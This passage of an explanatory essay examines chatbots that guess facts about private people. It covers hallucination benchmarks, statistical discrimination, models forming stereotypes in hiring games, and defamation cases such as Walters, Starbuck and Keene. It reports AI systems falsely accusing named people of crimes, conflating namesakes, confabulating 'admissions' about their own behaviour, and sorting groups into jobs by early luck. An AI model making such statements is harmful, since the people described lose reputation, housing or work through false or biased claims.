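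By late 2026, the top scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. This edition is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

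hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The published scores are enough to work out the rest of this table, in rounded figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. Carbon did so about 11% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. This rate matters more than accuracy for questions about someone like Marta, whom the model has never read about.

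When Carbon answered rather than declining, it was right about 93% of the time, so it would score above zero even at L = 9. Fable 5.1 would roughly break even at L = 3 and do badly at L = 9. A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining almost everything. On an earlier edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only about a billion parameters.

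The questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, but not private people. Jackson and colleagues drew them from authoritative publications, so each has a documented answer. A model could recognise that it doesn't know an obscure tax rule and still answer "Poland" based on the name Kowalczyk.

OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people, so it can't show what a model does when no such facts exist. Companies' own figures also depend heavily on how they measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and that OpenAI continued to change it. That rate isn't specific to questions about people.

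In an early informal test, the computer scientist Daniel Russell asked chatbots for a 500-word biography of Daniel Russell. One changed many of the "facts" on its second attempt. Another, Google's Bard, replied that it didn't have enough information. A web search could have prevented that failure, since the first 26 results for Russell's name and profession were all relevant. Both chatbots are long obsolete.

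### What a search changes

Web search makes models more accurate about things that somebody has written down. In the main part of HalluHard, where models had to support their claims with citations, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of unsupported claims from 60.0% to 30.2%. Search helped models find sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered research questions, search cut its rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still contained something the cited source didn't support. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may read their sources more carefully.

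Search can also help a model recognise that it has no information. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstained on invented concepts, probably because their searches found nothing. If a person has a rare name and no web page, an empty result is a good reason to decline to answer. But it doesn't show that the person has no criminal record, and a landlord who reads "I found no convictions" may think it does.

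A common name causes the opposite problem, because the search can find someone else. Suppose five women called Marta Kowalczyk live in Leeds, and the only page about any of them is a news report of a fraud conviction. If the user is equally likely to mean any of the five, a model that attributes the conviction to the woman the user means will be wrong four times in five, while citing a real source. In those cases, the report is what Thomson calls individualized evidence, but it is about a different individual. Confusions between namesakes have already led to lawsuits.

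Models have some trouble with ambiguous names even when they know every meaning. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, found that models of that time chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave few clues. Those tests used names shared by different kinds of thing, and two women with the same name in the same city should be harder to tell apart. Robertson and colleagues avoided the problem by adding dates of birth and death to their questions about people. A user asking about a new tenant or colleague may not know the person's age, so the chatbot should ask for an employer or another detail and not combine pages that share only a name.

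### What each position needs from the model

Even a model that guesses from group averages needs to distinguish people it has information about from people it doesn't. If it mistakes scant information about a namesake for information about Marta, it gives that information too much weight in Phelps's formula, and its guess departs from the base rate that was supposed to justify it. The results on obscure items suggest that this may happen most often to people with a few web pages.

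Some people think a model should say nothing about a person when it has only group odds, because odds aren't knowledge. For them, the familiarity signal may work better than a confidence threshold, because it responds to whether the model recognises the name. A developer could require a strong familiarity signal before allowing any unhedged statement about a person. Haiku's mistake about Karpathy shows that this wouldn't be enough, because a model can recognise a person without having learned the particular fact.

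People who object that a guess can wrong the person it describes can rely less on the model's internal signals. A developer could forbid the chatbot from saying anything about a private person's convictions unless it has found a source and matched it to the person by more than a name. That rule would work even if the model couldn't tell that it knows about Michael Jordan but not about Marta. The matching has to be reliable, though, and a name and a city aren't enough for that.

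Thresholds depend most on the model's self-knowledge. Carbon's results show that a model can meet a 90% threshold on specialised facts, so models are not always too overconfident for such a rule. To justify the same threshold for private people, a developer would need to test current models on volunteers who can check the answers, as Staufer and Morehouse did with GPT-4o. The volunteers would need to include many people whose names strongly suggest the wrong birthplace.

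## Whether guesses reinforce themselves

Some base rates depend partly on how people act on them. If employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to learn a skill, and the low expectation can then turn out to be accurate. The case for guessing takes base rates as given, which is right for birthplaces, since a chatbot's answer can't change where Marta Kowalczyk was born.

### Beliefs that come true

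Kenneth Arrow modelled this process in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973). Workers in his model choose whether to become more productive, whereas Phelps's model takes their productivity as given. If employers think less of one group, they pay its members less for the same work, which gives them less reason to acquire skills. Two groups that start out identical can therefore end up different just because employers expected a difference.

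In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Coate and Loury keep Arrow's idea but assume equal pay for equal work, because unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect. Employers discriminate instead in whom they assign to the better of two jobs. The model works like this:

1. Employers have a belief about what share of each group is qualified for the better job.
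2. Each worker takes a test or an interview. Qualified workers tend to score higher, but the score is only a rough guide. It is equally rough for both groups.
3. Employers combine the score with their belief and set a minimum score for each group. The less they think of a group, the higher the minimum.
4. Workers become qualified only by investing in themselves, for instance by studying hard at school. This costs some people more than others. Before they meet an employer, they weigh the cost against how much it would improve their chance of the better job, given the minimum score they expect to face.
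5. Their decisions determine what share of the group is qualified. If that share matches the belief in step 1, nobody has a reason to change, and economists call the result an equilibrium.

In symbols, a belief π confirms itself when

π = G(β(s*(π)))

Here s*(π) is the minimum score that employers set when they hold belief π, β is the benefit of investing when workers face that minimum, and G is the share of workers whose costs are no higher than that benefit. The equation can have several solutions, so employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both.

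### An example with two equilibria

Coate and Loury also give a simpler version, in which the only test results are "pass", "unclear" and "fail". Suppose a qualified worker passes 40% of the time and gets an unclear result 60% of the time. An unqualified worker gets an unclear result 20% of the time and fails 80% of the time. An employer gains 1 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the workers in each group. (These numbers are invented.)

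Only qualified workers pass and only unqualified ones fail, so the employer has to decide only about workers whose results are unclear. If promoting a qualified worker gains 1 and promoting an unqualified one loses 3, the employer gains on average by promoting these workers if more than 75% of them are qualified. This is the same threshold as for a chatbot when L is 3.

| Per 100 workers | Employers believe 80% are qualified | Employers believe 40% are qualified |
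|---|---|---|
| Qualified, with an unclear result | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified, with an unclear result | 4 | 12 |
| Gain from promoting the unclear cases | 48 − 12 = +36 | 24 − 36 = −12 |
| Employers' decision on unclear cases | Promote | Don't promote |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Benefit of training | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |

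In each column, the last row matches the belief at the top, so both beliefs are equilibria. If employers believe that 80% of a group are qualified, they promote the unclear cases, and training is worthwhile for the 80% of the group whose cost is below 0.8. If they believe that only 40% are qualified, they turn down the unclear cases, and training is worthwhile for only 40%.

The tipping point is a belief that 50% of a group is qualified. If employers initially believe that 51% of one group and 49% of the other are qualified, they will promote unclear cases only in the first group. The shares who are actually qualified will then move to 80% and 40%, so a two-point difference in belief becomes a real gap of 40 points.

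In the end, 84 of every 100 workers in the first group get the better job, compared with 16 in the second. Employers lose too, because they gain 68 from every 100 workers in the first group but only 16 from every 100 in the second.

A survey of these workers would show that the employers' figures were exactly right. By Phelps's reasoning, employers would be right to use them, and an accurate language model would repeat them. But Coate and Loury point out that a worker's group is informative here only because employers expect it to be, so it is a mistake to blame the gap on the group's inherent limitations. An accurate base rate can therefore result from the practice it seems to justify.

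Requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate doesn't always remove the stereotype. If the second group makes up less than about 19% of the workers in the example, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to promote even some of that group's workers who fail the test. In the only stable outcome, employers promote three-quarters of those who fail. This leaves the group little reason to train, and only 20% do so, half as many as before. Coate and Loury show that under other conditions, such as when the test reveals little, the same policy is certain to remove the stereotype.

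Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) tested a remedy in the laboratory. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, they first induced statistical discrimination in a game where participants played firms and workers, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring the workers who had been discriminated against. Discrimination practically disappeared under the subsidy, and the subsidy's size and duration made little difference.

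### False beliefs that look like dislike

Employers can also be wrong about a group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is hard to tell from an employer's decisions whether discrimination comes from a false belief about the group or dislike of it.

Suppose that two groups both average 50 in quality, and that Phelps's formula gives the test score half the weight. One employer hires anyone with an estimate of at least 50 but wrongly thinks that the second group averages 40. An applicant from that group then needs a score of 60, because 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. Another employer knows that both groups average 50 but dislikes the second and requires an estimate of at least 55 for its members. They also need a score of 60, because 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55. Both employers require a score of 50 from the first group, so they make the same decision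 about every applicant.

Researchers who send employers identical résumés under different names can show that employers discriminate, but not why. Measuring the groups' actual productivity isn't enough to identify the reason either. A researcher who found that both groups average 50 would correctly conclude that accurate beliefs can't explain the gap, but might then blame dislike, which is the wrong explanation for the first employer. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination. Nearly half tried to separate dislike from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether beliefs about the groups were accurate.

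They then ran their own experiment. People playing workers answered a series of questions. People playing employers saw 20 profiles, which listed details such as country, gender, age and favourite films. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, and they earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly.

Employers offered Americans less than Indians and women less than men. Americans and Indians had done equally well, while women had done worse than men by more than the gap in offers implied. The usual method would have suggested that employers disliked Americans and also men, even though they offered men more. But when Bohren and colleagues asked employers what they believed, they found that most of the apparent preference for Indians came from mistaken beliefs about how well Americans had done.

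Next, the researchers told employers the true averages and had them make offers to ten more workers. The offers moved significantly in the direction the correct figures implied. If dislike had caused the false beliefs, the new information should have made little difference.

A similar test could work on a language model. If a model underrates applicants from some group, it may have learned a false average, or later training may have given it something like a preference. A developer could put the true figures in the prompt and see whether the ratings change. If they do, better data might solve the problem. But unlike an employer, who may remember a correction, the model would need the figures in every prompt.

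Bohren and colleagues add that false beliefs can persist when people get little or no feedback on their decisions. Chatbots often get little or no feedback either. One that tells a landlord where Marta was born will probably never be told whether it was right.

### From 80/20 to 100/0

Arrow's mechanism applies only to facts that people can change in response to how others treat them, such as their training, occupation and criminal convictions. People can't change where they were born, but guesses about birthplaces can still distort the written record of them.

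If 80% of the women in a population were born in Poland, a chatbot that always answers "Poland" describes all of them as Polish-born. It is wrong about 200 women in every thousand, all of them born elsewhere. In the invented breakdown by age, 130 of those 200 are under 25, although only a fifth of all the women are that young. The mistakes therefore fall mainly on the daughters of immigrants, whom the description leaves out.

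Now suppose that some of these answers end up as text about the women, and that a later model learns its base rate from that text. If a share s of the women have only a chatbot's guess written about them, and the written records of the rest are true and representative, the text will put the share born in Poland at

0.8 + 0.2 × s

This comes to 90% when s is one half and 98% when s is nine-tenths. In the second case, the answer "Poland", which failed the threshold at L = 9, would seem to pass it easily, although its real chance of being right would still be 80%.

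Always giving the most likely answer is wrong about the fewest women but distorts the record most, while random answers in the right proportions would keep the total right but be wrong about more of the women. Answering "80% likely" avoids this trade-off, as long as whoever copies the answer keeps the figure.

### Routes back into the world

A model's guess can end up in text that models are later trained on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites two papers on models that learn from other models' output, *The Curse of Recursion* and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In Marta's case, this feedback would probably affect what models assume about her group more than what they recall about her. Models recall facts poorly when only a few documents mention them, so one web page calling her Polish-born might have little effect. But hundreds of pages saying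 the same about hundreds of women called Kowalczyk would strengthen the link between the surname and Poland.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with fictional people support part of this chain. They suggest that a model would guess more if the link in the text were stronger, whatever had strengthened it. How much the link grows in practice depends on how much guessed text about private people gets into training data, which the experiments didn't address.

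A guess can also spread when somebody copies it into a record. If a letting agent pastes "Polish-born" from a chatbot's answer into Marta's file, the next reader will see it as a record about her rather than a guess from her name. Suppose that reader starts with the base rate of 80% and treats the file as independent evidence, nine times as likely to say "Polish-born" if she was born in Poland as if she wasn't. The odds that she was born there rise from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. But the file adds no information beyond the surname, so the probability should have stayed at 80%. In Thomson's terms, the entry looks like individualized evidence but has the wrong cause, since the chatbot would have produced it wherever Marta was born. This example doesn't show how often such copying happens.

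The last route is through decisions, and it is the closest to Arrow's model. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models recommend places based partly on what they predict people like the user will prefer, even without evidence of what that user has liked. Models also tend to overlook the same venues. If a café that no model mentions loses customers, people will write less about it, and later models will be even less likely to mention it. The paper suggests that this loop could occur, but its measurements cover only one point in time.

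*Monocultural Biases* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure hiring biases in models from ten providers. Training after pretraining made models better at choosing applicants for their skills and experience, but it also made them 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. The study didn't test whether older workers respond by giving up on retraining, which Arrow's model would require.

### The hiring game

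Experiments with invented groups show that a decision maker can create a stereotype from nothing. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) recruited 1,310 people online to advise the mayor of a fictional town, Toma City. Its residents belonged to four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. Participants filled one vacancy at a time, across 20 kinds of job including doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. They chose which group's candidate to recommend, then learned whether that person had succeeded, and they earned more money for more successes.

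Every group had a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but participants didn't know this, and they came to choose different groups for different types of job. If a Tufa did well as a doctor, they tended to choose Tufas for similar jobs, and so didn't learn how the other groups would have done. Afterwards they rated some groups as more competent or caring than others.

An earlier, simpler game with the same four groups helps explain why early luck matters so much. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai et al. (2022) simulated a player who starts by giving every group a 50% chance of being helpful. One good experience with a group raises the player's estimate to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%. The estimates for the other groups stay at 50%, far below their true 90%, so the player has little reason to try them. The player has no prejudice and no memory limits, and uses a standard method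 to maximize earnings.

This mistake doesn't reduce a player's expected successes in the hiring game, which are 36 in 40 rounds whether the player spreads the jobs evenly or gives every doctor's post to a Tufa. Aigner and Cain expect competition to drive out employers who misjudge groups, but it can't do so when the misjudgement doesn't reduce profits.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play the hiring game. Each game lasted 40 rounds in one continuous conversation, and the researchers ran it 30 times for each model and type of prompt. They scored how strongly the model sorted the groups into four types of job. A score of 0 means every group's hires were spread evenly over the four types, and 2 means all of each group's hires went to a single type.

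| Who assigned the jobs | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, told to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models sorted the groups into different jobs more than people did. The jobs a group ended up in often changed from one game to the next, which suggests that the sorting came mostly from early results within each game rather than from associations with the invented names. Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones sorted more, even though such models usually do better on standard tests of bias. These models are now old, but the pattern gives no reason to assume that later ones avoid the problem.

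Wu and colleagues also tried several remedies. Raising the randomness of the models' output made little difference. Lowering the chance of success to 10% reduced sorting, since a player who keeps failing has to try other groups. In a similar task about where to settle refugees, telling models each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group by 0.70 points on average, while telling them hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Asking models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from a group it had already chosen for that type of job, worked best. With it, nearly every model sorted less than random choice would. But the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ, for instance in education.

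The candidates in the game never change, so the stereotype stays false, whereas the workers in Coate and Loury's model respond to the stereotype and make it true. The game's findings apply mainly to AI agents that make repeated decisions, see the results and remember them. A chatbot that answers one question about Marta and then forgets her isn't learning anything about women called Kowalczyk, but a recruitment agent might be if it keeps notes on which hires did well.

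### One answer among many

A defender of guessing can reply that one answer to one user is too small to matter. Coate and Loury's model supports this. In it, workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's change of policy doesn't affect their decisions. In the example, a single employer who began promoting the second group's unclear cases would lose 12 for every 100 workers, and no more workers would train. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refused to guess about Marta would give up a useful answer without changing anyone's prospects.

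The reply assumes many separate decision makers, but a few language models answer a very large number of people. *Monocultural Biases* cites a survey in which 62% of UK companies said they use AI in hiring. It also notes that discrimination used to vary widely between firms, so an applicant treated unfairly by one firm could try another. Suppose each of five employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one such applicant in 3,000. If all five rely on a model that always gives the same answer, they will all reject one in five.

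Real models fall between these extremes because they share some biases and not others. *Monocultural Biases* estimates that rates of "systemic exclusion" (roughly, being shut out across the market and not just by one firm) range from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. It also estimates that the shared bias against older workers makes these rates more unequal.

Coate and Loury conclude that breaking a stereotype requires employers to act together or a government to intervene. The same concentration could let a single developer do it. If most employers in the example used one hiring model, its developer could have it promote the unclear cases in both groups. Employers would lose money on the second group at first. But if workers in that group noticed the change and expected it to last, 80% of them would train, and employers would then gain 68 from every 100 workers in the group instead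 of 16.

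## Defamation law: false statements about a named person

Developers decide how readily a chatbot guesses about strangers, and the strangers have no say in it. But if a guess is false and damages someone's reputation, that person may be able to sue the company for defamation. (Lawyers call written defamation libel.)

### What Marta would have to show

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds has a criminal record, and it replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The model has no information about her, and she has no convictions.

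The rules vary by country and, in the United States, by state. In general, Marta has to show that the company made a false statement of fact about her to somebody else, and that it was the kind of statement that damages a reputation. American courts also require some fault by the company, and some require proof of harm.

Most of this is easy to show in Marta's case. The landlord knows which Marta Kowalczyk he means, so the answer is about an identifiable person. The answer was also published, because a statement to one other person counts as publication, as the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky explains in the National Constitution Center's *AI and Free Speech*. Marta would have no claim if she were the only person who had asked the chatbot about her.

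In England, where Marta lives, the company would have to prove that the accusation was true. But under the Defamation Act 2013, she would have to show that it had seriously harmed her reputation or was likely to. Most American courts also once presumed that a defamatory statement was false, according to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, but the modern trend is to make the plaintiff prove that it was.

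If Marta had committed the fraud, the answer would have been true by luck, and she would normally have no claim. The law differs here from the view that odds are not knowledge, under which an unhedged guess is objectionable even when it turns out to be true.

Many guesses don't meet another requirement for defamation because they don't damage anyone's reputation. The table uses the invented figures for the thousand women in Leeds with names like Marta's.

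| Flat answer | Women for whom it is false | Could it be defamatory? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Poland | 200 | No |
| She is a librarian | 960 | No |
| She has a conviction | 980 | Yes |
| She has no conviction | 20 | No |

Saying that someone was born in Poland doesn't discredit them, so Marta couldn't sue the company for defamation over that answer, even if it was false and a landlord who wanted a British tenant rejected her because of it. She might have a discrimination claim against the landlord.

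### One woman or a thousand

Members of a large group usually can't sue for defamation over a false statement about the group, because the statement isn't about any one of them. For example, if a chatbot said that women in Leeds with Polish surnames were thieves, none of those women could normally sue.

American courts make an exception when a group is so small that readers would apply the statement to each member. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a book insulted the staff of a department store. A federal court in New York let the salesmen's claim proceed because there were only 25 of them, but dismissed the saleswomen's claim because there were 382.

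Another exception applies when the context points to one person, as it often does with a chatbot. If a landlord asks about Marta and the chatbot replies that women with names like hers are usually thieves, he will naturally think the answer is about her. She could argue that it accuses her as clearly as if it had named her.

Marta would have little chance of winning a defamation claim over the sentence "About 2% of the women in Leeds with names like hers have a conviction", even if she lost the flat because of it, because the figure is accurate in the invented example. But "Marta has a conviction" would be false if she is one of the 980 women out of the thousand without one, and any of those women could have a claim if a chatbot said this about her. Statistical discrimination, which moves from a fact about a group to a judgement about one of its members, can therefore turn a lawful statement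 into a defamatory one.

### Why "probably" may not help

A hedge doesn't necessarily protect the speaker. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an Ohio newspaper argued that a column suggesting a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath was only the columnist's opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinions, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can imply that the speaker knows facts that show Jones lied. It asked instead whether the statement implied something that could be proven false.

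*Milkovich* was about opinions, but its reasoning also applies to odds. A court can establish whether Marta has a conviction. "Marta may have a conviction" would be true of almost any stranger, so a landlord who reads it will probably assume there was a particular reason to mention it. Thomson made a similar point about Alfred, who implied inside knowledge of a lottery when he had only the odds.

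The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a person who repeats a damaging rumour can be liable even if he calls it a rumour and, in principle, even if he says he doesn't believe it. Someone who writes "I may be misremembering" before falsely reporting a conviction for embezzlement can also be liable.

A chatbot faces less legal risk if it explains what its guess is based on. Courts often protect a conclusion when the speaker accurately states all the facts behind it, since listeners can then judge it for themselves. *Milkovich* limits this protection, because a speaker who gives incomplete facts, or draws a mistaken conclusion from them, can still imply something false. A chatbot avoids both problems if it says "I have no information about her" and then gives an accurate figure for the group.

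Volokh argues that a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can't work as a waiver, because a user who accepts the terms of service can't sign away Marta's rights. A newspaper also couldn't escape liability by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories may be wrong. A label saying that the text is fiction might work, but companies that sell chatbots as sources of information don't want to use one.

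### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court gave disclaimers more weight. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the group, of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors, he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's training data. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

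Most landlords know less about language models than Riehl did. A landlord who has asked a chatbot fifty questions and noticed no mistakes might reasonably believe the next answer, despite the chatbot's disclaimers. According to Goldman's blog, nobody could win a case like this if disclaimers were enough by themselves. The judge didn't have to hold that they were, because she also relied on Riehl's own knowledge.

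Walters would have lost even without the disclaimers. He admitted under questioning that the answer had caused him no actual damage, and he couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault.

### Public figures and private people

In the United States, the fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

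A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Volokh writes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the Constitution may allow liability without any fault for purely private matters, but almost all states require negligence anyway.

One reason for the difference is that public figures can reply publicly. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the Georgia court classed Walters as a public figure on the subject of gun rights partly because his large radio audience gave him a way to counter false claims. Marta has no such audience, and nearly everyone a model has no record of is a private person, who has less to prove under American defamation law than a public figure does.

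Walters failed to prove even negligence. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in trying to prevent such errors, and no one contradicted this. Marta would need to name a precaution that the company could have taken and didn't.

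### When the company has been told

Someone who has already complained to a company can argue that it knew its chatbot's statements were false. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, first complained to Google in December 2023, after its Bard chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. He also wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI made later, between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all 22 are false, and Google doesn't contend that they are true.

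In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case on July 24, 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so Adams didn't find Google liable. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people had done nothing. Because both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, he will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

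Google cited *Walters* and its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while nobody had yet established which warnings Starbuck's readers saw. She also noted that Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, as Georgia does on Google's reading of *Walters*. A landlord's doubts about the chatbot's answer therefore wouldn't by themselves defeat a claim in Delaware. Adams didn't decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

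The weakest part of Starbuck's case is the output of Google's AI when asked about its own behavior, which included claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams accepted both claims for now because she couldn't rule them out without evidence. Volokh calls such "admissions" red herrings on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) and considers the letters more important. He is probably right. A language model doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations, so such an exact count looks like another confabulation.

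James Keene's case against Google, in federal court in Chicago, also depends on what the company knew. While in prison for dealing drugs, Keene helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he alleges Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The suspected killer is serving a life sentence, and the model may have attributed it to Keene because the two men appear in the same articles. Hu and colleagues found similar errors when they asked about scientists.

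Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from reading the Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, finding that the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. In an amended complaint filed on October 14, Keene alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 for an "unknown error", but that an Overview still falsely called him a drug kingpin in September 2026. Durkin treats Keene as a public figure for this purpose, so Keene, like Starbuck, must prove actual malice.

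### Two people with one name

Some false statements combine facts that are each true of a different person. Jeffery Battle, who teaches about the aerospace business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had summarized his career and another man's prison sentence as if they belonged to one person. The other man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Volokh discusses the case in the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023). In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration without ruling on whether the summary was defamatory.

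A mix-up like this may be easier to call negligent than an invented statement would be. Developers know that people share names, and an obvious precaution is to match a second detail, such as an employer or date of birth, before attributing a crime to anyone.

A German court has ruled on a similar confusion. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to people searching for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and the AI Overview for those searches said that the company was known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the system had confused the publishers with other companies. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports that on May 28, 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible and issued a preliminary injunction barring it from repeating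 the claims.

Google had argued that users understand that AI can make mistakes. It had also left the text uncorrected after the publishers sent it a formal warning, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Google plans to appeal. An injunction of this kind stops a false statement without compensating anyone, and German courts can grant one without finding that the defendant was careless. If Marta is mainly concerned about the next landlord who asks, an injunction may help her more than damages would.

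### Three rules for developers

How much developers change their chatbots will depend on which mistakes they have to pay for. Courts could treat a chatbot like a car or a drug and ask whether its maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) supports some liability of this kind, but accepts that judges and juries would have to assess complicated technical claims.

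*More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests some precautions. A company could check that quotations appear in the training data, or stop its chatbot from using quotation marks. It could also have the model recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. Kalai and colleagues' check, which compares two answers to the same question, would probably miss a guess based on Marta's surname. It would be more likely to catch an invented conviction, because the crime, date and sentence would probably change between answers.

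Plaintiffs could also point out that Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is far lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, which is some evidence that a more cautious design is feasible. Fable's maker could reply that its model gets more questions right. A jury would then have to weigh the correct answers a more cautious model would withhold against the false ones it would avoid, which is the same tradeoff that the error penalty L represents.

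Volokh's second rule requires a company to act once someone tells it about a particular falsehood. It could add the claim to a list and block any answer that repeats it. Bookshops can already be similarly liable for selling a libellous book after learning what is in it. Volokh thinks reasonable attempts at blocking should protect a company from the charge of *knowingly* spreading a falsehood, even if some versions get through.

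Starbuck's list suggests that this could be hard. A filter for one kind of claim, such as sexual assault, wouldn't have blocked the others, such as the shooting or his supposed part in the Capitol riot. Blocking everything about a person would be more reliable, and users would lose little in Marta's case because the model has no information about her. But such a filter would have to distinguish her from other people with her name, or it would also block accurate answers about them.

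Under strict liability, the company would pay for every false and damaging statement, however careful it had been. The judge in *Walters* objected that OpenAI could not then operate ChatGPT without facing liability for its mistakes. That is true, but a company could continue if it could afford the claims, which would depend on how many people its chatbot defamed and how much each claim cost. English defamation law already holds publishers liable in many cases without proof of negligence, and English newspapers still publish, though they are careful about accusations.

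For private people, a design rule seems the best of the three. Unlike notice, it can protect someone before the first false statement, and it doesn't penalise a company for errors that nobody could have prevented.

### The free-speech reply

Critics of liability object that it would also suppress accurate answers. The Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* explains that a court that awards damages over speech is regulating it on behalf of the government. In *Sullivan*, an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement with factual errors, and the Supreme Court recognised that such awards could scare people out of criticising officials. According to Security Management (2026), however, the Munich court held that an AI Overview has no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces it.

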